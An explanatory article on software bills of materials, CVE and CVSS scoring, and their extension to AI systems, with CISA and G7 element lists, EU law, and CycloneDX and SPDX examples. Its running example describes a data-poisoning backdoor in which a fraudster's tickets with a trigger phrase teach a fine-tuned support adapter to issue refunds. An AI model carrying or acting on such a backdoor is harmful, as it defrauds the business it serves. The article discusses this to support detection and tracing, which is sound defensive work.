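# Software bills of materials and CVSS vulnerability scoring for AI systems

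## Bills of materials, vulnerability records and the parts of an AI system

A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable inventory of a piece of software's components and how they depend on one another. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates the severity of a security flaw on a scale from 0 to 10. Organisations use the inventory to check whether they run a flawed component, then use the score to help decide how quickly to act. Software engineers designed both for code, but companies and governments now also apply them to AI systems, where much of the behaviour comes from the model's weights. These are the numbers a model learns in training, stored in one or more large files.

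### Finding a flawed library

The standard example used to argue for SBOMs is Log4Shell, a flaw in Log4j that became public in December 2021. Log4j is a free Java library that programs use to write log entries. An attacker who could get a crafted piece of text into the log could run commands on the machine. Many companies ran Log4j without having chosen it, because it came inside other products, sometimes several layers down. For example, a company might buy an application that includes a search engine, which in turn writes its logs with Log4j. Zhang, Lyu and Habibi Gharakheili (2026), in *A Survey on Mapping Digital Systems with Bill of Materials*, describe Log4j as a hidden dependency that spread through cloud services, web servers, business software and mobile apps.

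A security team in that position has to find out where it runs the library. It can run a query if it has an SBOM for each product; otherwise, its staff have to search servers for file names and wait for suppliers to reply. *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and 17 partner bodies, defines an SBOM as a nested inventory in which each component may have subcomponents, which may have their own. An entry includes the component's name, version and producer, an identifier that vulnerability databases also use, and a hash, which is a short value that is computed from a file and changes if the file changes.

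CISA wants the inventory to be complete enough, down to the dependencies of dependencies, that a recipient who does not find a component in it can conclude that a new flaw in that component does not affect them. This standard is demanding because a single missing library can make that conclusion wrong.

### From a component's name to a repair

The query only works if somebody has published which component is flawed, in a form that software can match. Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) records provide this information. Each record is a public entry for one vulnerability and has a unique number, such as CVE-2021-44228 for Log4Shell.

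CVE numbers come from CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs), organisations entitled to assign them within an agreed scope. Many CNAs are suppliers who number the flaws in their own products; others are open-source foundations, research groups or national response teams. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), the CNA whose scope fits best has the first chance to assign a number. If the flaw is already public and that CNA declines or does not respond for 72 hours, a supervising organisation decides whether the flaw is a vulnerability and, if so, directs another CNA to number it.

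A vulnerability here is a weakness in a product that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. The record must identify at least one affected product and should identify the versions that contain a fix. Once a CNA has made a number public, it has 72 hours to publish the record.

New records usually reach the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), run by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), within an hour. According to NIST's *CVEs and the NVD Process*, analysts then add a category for the type of weakness, a CVSS score if the record has none, and a statement of the affected products and versions in a naming scheme called Common Platform Enumeration (CPE). A scanner can compare that statement with an inventory. The analysts no longer do this for every record. eSecurity Planet's *NIST Scales Back Vulnerability Scoring in 2026 as CVE Volume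 Surges* (2026) reports that they have concentrated on a narrower, high-impact set since 15 April 2026.

FIRST, a US non-profit that supports computer security incident response teams, owns the CVSS scoring rules. In its *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (2023), scoring starts with base metrics, which describe fixed properties of the flaw, such as whether an attacker can reach it over a network, whether the attacker needs an account first, whether a user has to open something, and how much damage follows. The organisation that maintains the product, or a third party such as the NVD, usually assesses these metrics. The assessments determine the base score, and a line of text called the vector string lists them so that others can see how the score was reached. NIST's *Vulnerability Metrics* gives the usual labels, which are critical for 9.0 and above, high for 7.0 to 8.9, medium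 for 4.0 to 6.9, and low for anything lower but above zero.

CVSS "is not a measure of risk", according to the same NIST page. The base score assumes a reasonable worst case and ignores who runs the software and why, so a flaw that scores 9.8 on a shop's payment server also scores 9.8 on a disconnected laptop. Users can make the score reflect their own risk better by adding threat metrics (whether anyone is exploiting the flaw) and environmental metrics (what protects the machine and how much it matters), but only they have that information, and the NVD publishes only base scores. CVSS does not cover other considerations, such as the number of customers affected or the money at stake. A high score can also reflect a lack of information, because NIST's stated practice is to assume the worst and score a vulnerability 10.0 when a supplier announces it without giving details.

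The supplier corrects the code, releases a new version and should update the CVE record to name that version. A supplier whose product includes the flawed library can also use the Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX) format to state whether the flaw affects that product, which may save customers an unnecessary emergency response. The user then finds the component in the inventory, decides how urgent the update is and installs the new version, which should come with its own SBOM.

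### Where the tools came from

Factories used bills of materials long before software developers did; Zhang and colleagues trace them to First World War weapons drawings that itemised the parts. The CVE programme dates from 1999. CVSS grew out of work by the National Infrastructure Advisory Council, which advises the US president, and according to Cisco it appeared on the US Department of Homeland Security's website on 23 February 2005. SPDX, one of the two widely used formats for software bills of materials, began in 2011, largely to track the licences of reused code. The other, CycloneDX, followed in 2018 and was designed with vulnerabilities in mind.

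A US executive order of May 2021 on the security of software sold to federal agencies turned the SBOM into a policy instrument. On 12 July 2021 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the US Commerce Department, published the first minimum elements, a baseline for what an SBOM should contain. The CISA guidance of July 2026 replaced them.

By then, AI developers had their own form of documentation, the model card. Researchers proposed it in 2018 as a document published with a model to state the model's purpose, training data, evaluation results and limits, and the model-sharing platform Hugging Face later adopted it. Model cards are useful, but Safronov, McCaigue and colleagues (2025) point out in *TAIBOM* that readers have to trust the developer, because nothing in a model card lets them check that the data or the model is the one described. SBOM formats began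 to include this kind of information in June 2023, when version 1.5 of CycloneDX added fields for model cards and datasets. SPDX added similar fields in 2024. An SBOM extended in this way is called an AI bill of materials (AIBOM), "ML-BOM" or "SBOM for AI", among other names.

### The parts of an AI system

Suppose an online shop runs a customer-support assistant that answers typed questions and can call a refund tool to send money back to a customer's card. The shop downloaded an open-weight base model, a general-purpose model whose developer has released its weights. It then fine-tuned the model, training it further on a narrower set of examples, here the shop's old customer tickets. PyTorch 2.5.1, a widely used machine-learning framework, loads the fine-tuned model.

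| Part | What it does | In the shop's assistant | Code? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serving code | Receives requests, passes them to the model, acts on the output | The chat service and the refund tool | Yes |
| Framework and libraries | Load the model and carry out its arithmetic | PyTorch 2.5.1 and everything it depends on | Yes |
| Weight files | Hold the numbers learned in training | The open-weight base model | No |
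| Adapter | Adds a small set of extra weights that change the base model's behaviour | The file that came out of fine-tuning | No |
| Tokeniser and configuration | Split text into the units the model processes; set the model's size and layout | Files downloaded with the base model | Mostly data, which library code reads |
| Training and fine-tuning data | Supply the examples from which the weights come | The base model's training data, which the shop has never seen, and its own tickets | No |
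| Prompts | Give the model standing instructions in plain language | A page of text on tone and on when to offer a refund | No |
| Hosted model | Answers requests from another company's servers | None: the shop runs its own model | Code and weights together, both out of the customer's reach |

The adapter is the one part of the model that the shop made. Fine-tuning could change every number in the base model, but that is expensive and produces a second file as large as the first. In the most common design, the base weights stay as they are and training produces a correction to them. If one layer of the model multiplies its input by a large grid of numbers *W*, the adapter supplies two thin grids *A* and *B*, and the layer uses *W* + *BA* in place of *W*. For a grid of 4,096 by 4,096, about 16.8 million numbers, an adapter of width 16 needs only 131,072, or less than one per cent. The adapter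 file is small and cheap to replace, but it is useless without the exact base model it belongs to.

Safronov and colleagues class weights as a type of data, which makes sense because nobody wrote them and they do nothing until a program reads them. But some file formats for weights can also carry instructions that run when a program opens the file, so a weights file may contain code. Prompts are also hard to classify as data or code. They are ordinary prose, but changing one sentence in the shop's prompt could alter who gets a refund.

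An ordinary SBOM covers the top two rows of the table well. It may omit the rest, because CISA allows an SBOM to exclude files that are not code. The shop's supplier could therefore deliver an SBOM that meets the guidance and lists PyTorch and every library beneath it, but omits the base model, the adapter and the tickets. The rule that a missing entry means "not affected" then fails for the parts that make this an AI system. CISA acknowledges that its minimum elements may not capture all the components of AI software, and mentions model cards and their equivalent for datasets as possible sources of the missing information. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) has published a voluntary list of additional entries for models, datasets and connections to outside services.

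### Flaws in code and flaws in weights

Better inventories would close part of the gap, but the next step, recording vulnerabilities, is a harder problem. Two hypothetical flaws in the shop's assistant illustrate the difficulty.

In the first case, a researcher discovers that the PyTorch function for loading weight files will run commands hidden in a malicious file. The fault is in specific lines of that function. PyTorch's developers can look up which releases contain those lines, rewrite them, and confirm that the malicious file no longer works. A CVE record can hold all of these facts. The shop's SBOM lists PyTorch 2.5.1, a scanner matches it to the record, and the shop upgrades without changing how its assistant answers customers.

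In the second, a fraudster has spent months sending the shop support tickets that all contain the same odd phrase and all end in a refund. The shop fine-tunes on them, and the adapter learns to give a refund whenever the phrase appears. Placing harmful examples in training data is called data poisoning. Here it creates a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. The backdoor can't be traced to a line of code because it comes from a great many weights acting together, and an engineer who opened the file would see only numbers. Checking the hash wouldn't reveal it either, since the file is exactly the one the shop made.

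It is hard to tell which versions the flaw affects. If the shop trains a new adapter every month on overlapping sets of tickets, the backdoor may be strong in one, faint in another and absent from a third. The shop can only find out by testing each adapter with the trigger phrase, which it does not know. Patching the flaw is no easier. The shop could remove the bad tickets, if it can identify them, and train again, but the new adapter will differ from the old one in other ways too and will need full testing. It could also block the phrase in the serving code, but this would leave the weights unchanged, and a slightly different phrase might still work.

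The shop's adapter would probably have no CVE record to match against, either. The CVE Program's rules advise against assigning numbers to flaws in products that were never publicly available, and nobody outside the shop has ever had the adapter. The rules also forbid CNAs to assign or refuse a number solely because the technology is machine learning, and they allow a product altered to include a backdoor to count as vulnerable.

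Flaws in code and flaws in models differ here in degree. Many code flaws are never patched, particularly in products their makers no longer support, and CNAs still assign them CVE IDs. A developer who finds a backdoor in a published weight file can withdraw the file, identify it by its hash and release a replacement, so the two files are much like an affected version and a fixed one. The developer would find it much harder to tell which of the adapters and fine-tuned copies that other people have built on that file still carry the backdoor.

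## Deciding what the bill of materials must contain

A supplier can fully follow the general guidance and still leave the model out of its SBOM. In 2026, government agencies tried twice to specify what else an SBOM should contain. In May, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group published a list of entries for AI systems, and in July, CISA and its partners updated the general list, which applies to all software, including AI. Both lists are voluntary. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act will make an SBOM compulsory for many products from December 2027, but that SBOM can contain much less than either list recommends.

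### The general list

CISA and its partners ask for 17 data fields, nine about the SBOM itself and eight about each component in it. The 2021 list had seven. The table shows how the shop might fill in the new list, with PyTorch as the component. Three rows combine two fields each.

| Field | What the shop's SBOM would hold | In the 2021 list? |
|---|---|---|
| **The SBOM** | | |
| Author | The shop, because its staff ran the tool | Yes |
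| Author signature | A digital signature by the shop | No |
| Format name and version | CycloneDX or SPDX, with the version number | No |
| Tool name and version | The program that generated the SBOM | No |
| Generation context | Whether the tool worked before, during or after the build | No |
| Timestamp | When the shop last changed the SBOM | Yes |
| SBOM version | 1 for the first issue, 1.1 after a small correction | No |
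| **Each component** | | |
| Name | PyTorch | Yes |
| Version | 2.5.1 | Yes |
| Producer | The organisation that develops PyTorch | Yes, as "supplier" |
| Identifiers | At least one key for looking PyTorch up in databases | Yes, less strictly |
| Hash value and algorithm | A value computed from the PyTorch package, and the method used | No |
| Licence | The terms on which PyTorch is available | No |
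| Dependency relationship | The libraries that PyTorch needs | Yes |

Several of the new fields help a reader judge how far to trust the SBOM. The generation context is useful because a tool that reads source code lists the libraries the developers asked for, whereas a tool that examines the finished program lists what it can recognise there, so two SBOMs made in good faith for the same release may differ. The signature shows who issued the SBOM and that nobody has altered it since, but a signed list can still be wrong or incomplete, and CISA's minimum elements do not cover methods for checking that. CISA replaced "supplier" with "producer" because it was often unclear whether a supplier was the organisation that wrote a component or the one that distributed it.

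CISA also sets out six practices, which include the biggest change from 2021: an SBOM should now list every component, however deeply nested. The earlier text covered only top-level dependencies, the components that a product uses directly, because the tools of the time could not reliably go further. An SBOM could therefore have complied with the old rule and still omitted Log4j if the library came inside another component.

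If a field is empty, the SBOM's author should now state whether the information is unknown or the author is withholding it, a distinction the 2021 text did not make. This matters for AI because the shop does not know what data the base model was trained on, while the model's developer may know and prefer not to tell. Recipients may treat an SBOM as incomplete if its author withholds essential details about a component.

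CISA has also become less forgiving of errors. The 2021 guidance called for recipients to accommodate mistakes, since few suppliers had much practice. CISA now says that suppliers should correct errors promptly and that customers may consider those errors when they assess risk.

Each new version or update of the software should come with a new SBOM, and the SBOM's author should issue a revised one after finding an error or learning more about a component. This is awkward for online services, which may change many times a day. CISA suggests that customers could fetch snapshots automatically and leaves further rules for later. It does not settle whether the shop's monthly adapter, which arrives without a code change, counts as a new version.

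### The G7 list: the system and its models

Cybersecurity agencies from the G7 countries, led by Italy and Germany, wrote their list with the European Commission between August 2025 and February 2026. The agencies intend its 50 elements, grouped into seven "clusters", to add to the general list. The list will probably change as AI does, according to the French agency ANSSI's announcement, *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026).

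The first cluster, Metadata, repeats CISA's nine fields about the SBOM and adds a broader kind of dependency relationship. CISA treats one component as a dependency of another if the other needs it to operate. That definition fits the shop's adapter and its base model, but it fits less well if somebody fine-tunes every weight in the base model and saves the result as a new file, because the new file runs without the original. The G7 relationship also covers a component that is "largely derived" from another. If the base model turned out to contain a backdoor, an investigator would need that link to find the models derived from it.

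The system cluster describes the whole assistant. It records the assistant's name, version, producer, components, date of last update, accepted inputs and intended use. Two further elements, data flow and data usage, are more useful for security. Data flow shows where information travels, here from the customer's message to the model and from the model to the refund tool. If the shop rented a hosted model instead, data flow would also show the connection to the other company's servers. Data usage covers whether the system logs what people type and whether anyone uses those logs to improve the model. The shop would have to state that customers' tickets go into the next round of fine-tuning, and an attentive reader could infer from that entry that a customer can influence the training data.

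Thirteen elements describe each model, including its identifier. *Driving AI Transparency*, a memo by Friedman and Leiserson (2026) for the US think tank the Institute for Security and Technology, points out that a name is not enough to identify a model, because names are not unique and organisations reuse and shorten them. The G7 group therefore wants at least one identifier that software can process, and all of them if a model has several. It suggests schemes already used for ordinary software, including CPE and package URLs (purl). Any later search for known vulnerabilities starts from the identifier.

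The model's hash identifies the exact file that the entry describes. If the base model's developer announced that a download site had been serving a tampered copy, the shop could compare hashes and know within minutes whether it had that copy. The hash would not help if the developer's original file were bad.

The group puts a model's lineage, meaning which earlier model it came from, in the general description, next to its capabilities and known weaknesses. This is a poor place for it because, although a person can read it there, the group does not require a form that a program could search. Friedman and Leiserson give lineage its own field and call it critical for tracing newly discovered risks, though they admit that lineage is hard to state precisely if developers have retrained a model extensively or merged several models.

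Training properties cover the techniques used to produce the weights, such as the type of learning, the stages of fine-tuning and any use of human feedback. Someone could have added harmful examples at any of those stages, so an investigator would want a list of them. However, the group suggests entering a link to documentation such as a model card. The signature on the SBOM protects the link but not the linked page, which its owner can change at any time.

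The group lets a model have several producers, such as one company that trained it and another that fine-tuned it, while CISA allows only one producer for each component. The shop can satisfy both rules by listing the base model and the adapter separately. A company that has merged the two into one file would have to choose which rule to follow. The remaining model elements include the architecture and size, the kinds of input and output, the licence and links to research papers.

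### Datasets and the remaining clusters

Ten elements describe each dataset used at any point in the model's life, including datasets used only for testing. The most detailed element is provenance, which covers who contributed the data, how they collected it (for example, by crawling the web or under a commercial agreement), who labelled it, and what cleaning and filtering followed. If another model generated the data, the entry should describe how it did so. For the shop's tickets, the important fact would be that members of the public wrote them.

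A dataset also gets an identifier and a hash. Before searching its archived tickets for the fraudster's phrase, the shop would have to show that they are the ones it trained on, which it could do with the hash. Friedman and Leiserson warn that very large datasets and loose collections, such as documents in a shared folder, are difficult to hash, and they would accept any equivalent check that identifies the version. The hash also changes when the dataset changes for ordinary reasons, such as a customer having a ticket deleted, so the shop has to keep a record of why.

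The sensitivity element records whether the data includes personal, financial, medical, copyrighted or national-security material. This helps indicate how much damage a leak could do, since models can reproduce parts of their training data. The dependency element lists the software used to create and maintain the dataset, such as labelling and filtering tools, and any earlier dataset it derives from. An attacker who controls a labelling tool can poison the data without directly modifying the model, so the tool belongs in the inventory as much as PyTorch does. The cluster also has elements for the dataset's content, intended use, licence and statistical properties.

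These entries would help after the fraud by showing which adapters the shop had trained on which tickets, but they would not have exposed the fraudster, whose tickets were real.

The infrastructure cluster has two elements, one for the software needed to deliver and run the system and one for a link to a hardware bill of materials. Frameworks such as PyTorch belong under infrastructure, but the group also includes them in the system cluster and mentions them under the model's description. Two suppliers could easily file the same library in different places, so a customer's software would have to search all three.

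The security cluster covers protective measures, certifications, the producer's security contact and a link to a database of known vulnerabilities. The protective measures include encryption and filters against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model reads. The last cluster, key performance indicators, covers security test results and operational figures such as uptime and response time.

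Response time is an odd element to include in a bill of materials, and its inclusion supports one of Friedman and Leiserson's criticisms. They argue that elements such as "security controls" are so open-ended that organisations will need much standardisation work before they can fill them in consistently. They also object that the list cannot serve as a baseline because it is not mandatory. That objection is weaker, because CISA's list is also voluntary and still gives suppliers a clear target. The vagueness is a more serious problem, because customers cannot compare suppliers that have interpreted the same element differently.

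### Where the two lists do not fit

The G7 list adds the models and datasets that CISA lets an SBOM omit, but this helps only if the customer knows that the supplier followed both lists. The G7 group did not write its own rule on how complete the inventory must be, so the general rule applies, including its exemption.

Hashes are a second weak point. CISA defines a component's hash as a value computed from an "executable component artifact", roughly the file that a computer runs. PyTorch consists of such files, but a model's weights do not run by themselves. Yet the G7 group uses the same definition for its model hash, and mentions weights only in a column of examples that it describes as illustrative. A supplier who took the definition literally could leave the weights unhashed. The group's definition for datasets is clearer, because it refers to the hash of the dataset itself.

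Its example for models, "the weights or model file or other model related artifacts", also leaves open which files to hash. Developers often split a large model across several files and keep the tokeniser and configuration in others. One supplier might hash a single weight file and another the entire download, so they would publish different hashes for the same model. Someone could also swap the tokeniser, which changes what the model receives, without affecting the hash of the weights.

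The group considered an element for autonomy, the extent to which a system makes decisions by itself. It recognised that this would help people assess the damage from a compromise, particularly as AI agents spread, but decided against a separate element because jurisdictions may handle autonomy differently, including through safety requirements. For the shop's assistant, the data-flow entry would show a connection to the refund tool, but no element would record whether the assistant can send £500 without staff approval, although that determines how much the backdoor is worth to the fraudster.

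An extra field would help only partly. Friedman and Leiserson note that an agent may start up for one task, act with borrowed permissions, call outside tools and disappear when it has finished. An AIBOM can list the parts a company used to build the system, but not what the system is doing at a given moment.

### What the law requires

The Cyber Resilience Act covers hardware and software products sold in the EU. Annex I of the official text on EUR-Lex requires manufacturers to document their products' components and draw up an SBOM in a common machine-readable format, "covering at the very least the top-level dependencies". Manufacturers must include the SBOM in the technical documentation, which they must keep available to national authorities for ten years or the product's support period, whichever is longer. The European Commission's *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely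 Cyber Resilience Act implementation*, dated 27 July 2026, gives 11 December 2027 as the start of the Act's main obligations. The duty to report exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents began on 11 September 2026.

The legal minimum is thus about the same as the voluntary minimum of 2021. A manufacturer could comply with an SBOM that stops one level above Log4j and so omits it. According to *Germany's work on SBOM in the context of EU's CRA* (2024), a presentation by BSI, the German cybersecurity agency, manufacturers have to maintain the SBOM for their own vulnerability management and give it to the market surveillance authority on request. They do not have to publish it, so customers might never see it. The SBOM clause does not mention models or datasets.

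The shop only uses its assistant, so it would probably have no duty under the Act to draw up an SBOM, but a company that sold the same assistant to other shops probably would. The Commission's non-binding July guidance covers some of the harder cases, including open-source software and products that rely on remote servers for processing. The guidance on remote processing is relevant to companies that offer hosted models.

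The EU's AI Act deals more directly with the model itself. According to Friedman and Leiserson, Annex IV requires technical documentation of a system's architecture, software components, training methods, datasets, data provenance and testing. This covers much of the G7 list, but the Act does not require an AIBOM, so a developer could supply the same facts in ordinary prose that no scanner can match against anything. Annex IV also applies only to systems the Act classes as high-risk, and a shop's support assistant is unlikely to be one. *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026), a June briefing from the law firm Morgan Lewis, describes the Act's parallel obligations as still to come ("binding once in effect") and suggests that following the G7 list could help companies meet at least some of them.

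India's national response team, CERT-In, issued its *Technical Guidelines on Bill of Materials* as guidance without the force of legislation. The second version covers AI and hardware as well as software. CISA cites the guidelines as evidence of international support for SBOMs, and CERT-In is one of CISA's partners on the 2026 list.

CISA's new list does not require any US federal agency to ask for an SBOM. In June 2026, Friedman and Leiserson were still urging policymakers to commit to an AIBOM requirement and offering draft wording for contracts. Congress took a narrower approach to hardware in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2023, which requires government contractors to certify that they do not use components from three named Chinese companies. A contractor can only certify this honestly if it knows what is in its products, whether or not it keeps a formal bill of materials.

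### Why suppliers do or do not provide an AIBOM

Because suppliers are rarely compelled to write a bill of materials, much depends on whether they see an advantage in doing so. Friedman led the US government's work on SBOMs at two agencies, and his memo with Leiserson is based on that kind of experience and on argument rather than on a survey of suppliers.

Friedman and Leiserson attribute slow adoption mainly to the lack of agreement on what an AIBOM must contain. A supplier that builds the tooling now may collect data that no customer uses, or may find later that customers want something else. If each customer writes its own list, the supplier has to present similar facts in several ways, and the customers need special software to read the results. Friedman and Leiserson expect companies faced with such demands to oppose the requirement altogether. They fault the G7 group for consulting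 less widely than the original SBOM effort, in which software companies, open-source developers and security researchers worked out a common minimum together.

Secrecy is harder to fix. Many of the largest commercial developers treat their training data and model lineage as trade secrets, so this information will often be missing for the most widely used models. Friedman and Leiserson would keep the fields anyway and have suppliers mark the gaps, hoping that visible gaps and customer pressure will make disclosure the norm. This may work on a supplier competing for a large contract. Until the information is disclosed, an entry marked "withheld" accurately shows that it is missing but gives an investigator nothing to search.

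Some suppliers do not know the answers themselves. A company that buys a dataset may have no record of how earlier owners filtered it.

Legal exposure may also discourage disclosure. According to Friedman and Leiserson, one advantage of bills of materials is that a product that deviates from its list may be in breach of contract on its face. Buyers would welcome that, but a cautious supplier might respond by listing as little as the contract allows.

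Suppliers still have reasons to keep an AIBOM. Knowing their own components helps them make better purchasing decisions, see where they rely too heavily on one source, and answer customers more cheaply. Friedman and Leiserson give the example of a European company that wants assurance that nobody collected the training data outside a data-protection regime. A supplier with good records could answer quickly, without handing over the dataset. They know of more than one major contractor that claims to keep AIBOMs internally already, possibly in anticipation of government requirements. Italy has tried offering a reward, and Agenzia per la Cybersicurezza Nazionale's *Linee guida per l’applicazione dei criteri di premialità* (2025) set out which fields of a bill of materials count towards bonus criteria under a 2024 law and which do not.

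Friedman and Leiserson would start by requiring suppliers to keep records, but not to share them. The payment-card industry already has a similar rule, which requires companies to keep an inventory of their custom software and its third-party components but doesn't prescribe a format. Such a rule could be extended to models and datasets before there is agreement on which fields the records should contain. Its weakness is that customers would have to take the supplier's word that the records exist and are good enough. The main deterrents to false claims would be contract law and the penalties for making them.

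A working group of suppliers, customers, researchers and agencies would settle the minimum contents of an AIBOM. Friedman and Leiserson suggest starting with 21 fields, 12 for datasets and nine for models, which is fewer than half the number on the G7 list. Their draft legislation would give officials 540 days to finalise the list and another 180 to write it into procurement rules. Even if Congress passed the legislation immediately, government buyers might wait almost two years before their contracts had to include an AIBOM.

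## Writing the record for a model and its datasets

A supplier who has decided what to record needs a file format that other companies' software can read. The two main formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, can both describe models and datasets. CycloneDX keeps most facts about a component inside that component's entry, while SPDX also gives each link between two components its own entry. This difference matters most when someone wants to trace a model back to its data.

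### A model as a CycloneDX component

OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, develops CycloneDX, and the standards body Ecma International publishes it as ECMA-424. Most CycloneDX files use JSON, a plain-text format of named fields and values. The core of the file is a list of components, each with a type. Version 1.7 has 13 types, including `machine-learning-model` and, for datasets, `data`.

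Ecma International's *CycloneDX Bill of Materials Standard* allows a `modelCard` object only in a model's entry. The object has three main parts. `modelParameters` covers how the model learned, its task, architecture and datasets, and the kinds of input and output it handles. `quantitativeAnalysis` holds test results. `considerations` covers intended users and uses, technical limits, trade-offs, ethical risks, effects on disadvantaged groups and energy consumption.

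These parts are all optional and many of the fields accept any text, so a program that checks a file against the format can confirm little beyond the file's structure. For instance, an example in OWASP CycloneDX's *Authoritative Guide to AI/ML-BOM* (March 2026) gives the model Qwen-7B a score of 58.2 on a general-knowledge test, with a confidence interval from 94.28 to 95.72. The score is far outside the interval, but the program would accept both because each number is in a permitted field.

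### The shop's assistant in CycloneDX

The record below covers the main parts of the shop's assistant. The names, commit and hashes are invented, and the base model has a single weight file to keep the example short.

```json
{
  "bomFormat": "CycloneDX",
  "specVersion": "1.7",
  "serialNumber": "urn:uuid:11111111-2222-4333-8444-555555555555",
  "version": 1,
  "metadata": {
    "component": {
      "type": "application",
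      "bom-ref": "assistant",
      "name": "support-assistant"
    }
  },
  "components": [
    {
      "type": "framework",
      "bom-ref": "pytorch",
      "name": "torch",
      "version": "2.5.1",
      "purl": "pkg:pypi/torch@2.5.1"
    },
    {
      "type": "machine-learning-model",
      "bom-ref": "base",
      "name": "example-lab/base-7b",
      "version": "0123456789012345678901234567890123456789",
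      "purl": "pkg:huggingface/example-lab/base-7b@0123456789012345678901234567890123456789",
      "components": [
        {
          "type": "file",
          "name": "model.safetensors",
          "hashes": [{
            "alg": "SHA-256",
            "content": "0123456789abcdef0123456789abcdef0123456789abcdef0123456789abcdef"
          }]
        }
      ]
    },
    {
      "type": "machine-learning-model",
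      "bom-ref": "adapter",
      "name": "support-adapter",
      "version": "2026-11",
      "hashes": [{
        "alg": "SHA-256",
        "content": "fedcba9876543210fedcba9876543210fedcba9876543210fedcba9876543210"
      }],
      "pedigree": {
        "ancestors": [{
          "type": "machine-learning-model",
          "name": "example-lab/base-7b",
          "purl": "pkg:huggingface/example-lab/base-7b@0123456789012345678901234567890123456789"
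        }]
      },
      "modelCard": {
        "modelParameters": {
          "approach": { "type": "supervised" },
          "datasets": [{ "ref": "tickets" }]
        }
      }
    },
    {
      "type": "data",
      "bom-ref": "tickets",
      "name": "support-tickets",
      "version": "2026-10",
      "hashes": [{
        "alg": "SHA-256",
        "content": "0a1b2c3d4e5f67890a1b2c3d4e5f67890a1b2c3d4e5f67890a1b2c3d4e5f6789"
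      }],
      "data": [{
        "type": "dataset",
        "classification": "confidential",
        "sensitiveData": ["Customer names and order details"]
      }]
    }
  ],
  "dependencies": [
    { "ref": "assistant", "dependsOn": ["pytorch", "base", "adapter"] },
    { "ref": "adapter", "dependsOn": ["base"] }
  ],
  "compositions": [
    { "aggregate": "incomplete", "dependencies": ["pytorch"] }
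  ]
}
```

The first four fields give the format, the format's version, the record's serial number and its issue number. If the shop corrects the record, it keeps the serial number and raises the issue number. CycloneDX accepts only whole numbers for the issue, so even a small correction to issue 1 makes it issue 2, not 1.1. `metadata` names the product that the record describes. Each `bom-ref` labels an entry so that other parts of the file can refer to it.

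PyTorch's entry has a type, a name, a version and a package URL (purl). The purl `pkg:pypi/torch@2.5.1` contains a source (PyPI, the main public collection of Python packages), a package name and a version. PyTorch's developers publish it on PyPI as `torch`, but one of OWASP's examples has `pkg:pypi/pytorch`. A scanner that looked up that name could miss PyTorch's vulnerabilities.

The base model's version is a commit, which identifies one saved state of its Hugging Face repository. The same commit appears in the model's purl. The nested `components` list contains the weight file, whose `hashes` field gives the algorithm, SHA-256, and the resulting value.

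The adapter is a single file, so its hash sits directly in its entry. The adapter has no purl because the shop never published it. The `pedigree` field records what a component came from, and here it lists the base model as the adapter's ancestor. CycloneDX expects a full component there, so the entry repeats the base model's name and purl instead of using the label `base`. The model card shows that training was supervised, meaning the examples came with the right answers, and points to the tickets.

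The entry for the tickets has the type `data`, a version and a hash of the archive that holds them. Its inner `data` list marks the tickets as a confidential dataset and describes the sensitive information in them.

The `dependencies` field lists PyTorch, the base model and the adapter as dependencies of the assistant, and the base model as a dependency of the adapter. The tickets are missing from this graph because the assistant can run without them. An investigator whose software followed only the dependency graph would therefore miss the fraudster's tickets, and would have to search the model cards as well to find them.

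The last entry, under `compositions`, marks the list of PyTorch's own dependencies as incomplete. A full record would include those dependencies, along with producers, licences and a hash for PyTorch. It would also list the tokeniser and the prompt template, which OWASP CycloneDX recommends treating as labelled components. If the shop rented a hosted model, the model would go in a separate list of services, with fields for the service's address, how callers prove their identity and what data flows each way.

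### The same facts in SPDX

SPDX groups its fields into profiles. The AI profile covers matters such as a model's type, field of use, limitations, energy consumption and compliance with standards, and the Dataset profile does the same job for data. In SPDX 3, the base model and the adapter would be AI packages, the tickets a dataset package, PyTorch an ordinary package and the weight file a file. Hashes go in a field called `verifiedUsing`. The links between these entries would be:

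| From | Relationship | To |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant | `dependsOn` | PyTorch, base model, adapter |
| Adapter | `dependsOn` | Base model |
| Adapter | `descendantOf` | Base model |
| Adapter | `trainedOn` | Tickets |
| Base model | `contains` | Weight file |

The fourth row is more precise than its CycloneDX equivalent, the `datasets` field, which covers both training and evaluation data. If the shop kept a second batch of tickets only for testing, CycloneDX would put both batches in the same list, and an investigator would have to read the descriptions to find out which one could have poisoned the adapter. SPDX has a separate `testedOn` relationship, so a program could tell the two batches apart.

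Every SPDX entry, including every relationship, needs its own identifier and a note of who created it and when. This makes the file longer and harder for a person to read, although software can follow the links in either direction.

SPDX also has a field for autonomy, which the G7 group left out, and its technical team's working list includes a proposed "automationLevel" field. The shop could at least flag that its assistant acts alone, but it would have to put the refund limit in free text.

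### One record or several

The shop could put everything in one file, as above, or link separate records. One form of CycloneDX link combines a record's serial number, its issue number and the label of an entry inside it. The adapter's model card could use such a link to point to a separate record for the tickets.

Separate records suit information that belongs to different people. The base model's developer knows far more about that model than the shop does. If the developer publishes a record, the shop can link to it instead of keeping a copy that could go out of date. The shop may also want to show customers what software it runs without revealing the details of its ticket archive.

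But a link is only useful to someone who can open the other file. The link also includes the file's issue number, so it still points to the old issue after a correction. A company that sold the assistant would do better to deliver one file with every component's name, version, identifier and hash, and put only the longer descriptions in linked records. Its customers could then search for a bad component without requesting a second document.

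### Naming a model

A name such as `example-lab/base-7b` refers to whatever the developer currently keeps in that repository, so the weights could change while the name stays the same. Adding a commit identifier to the purl removes this ambiguity, because Git, the repository's version-control system, computes the identifier from the repository's files and history. A branch name such as `main` doesn't remove it, because the branch moves to the newest commit.

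OWASP's guide pins most of its models this way, but its example of a fine-tuned Llama model names the parent without a commit. If Meta found that one upload of the parent was bad, nobody could tell from that record whether the fine-tuned model came from that upload.

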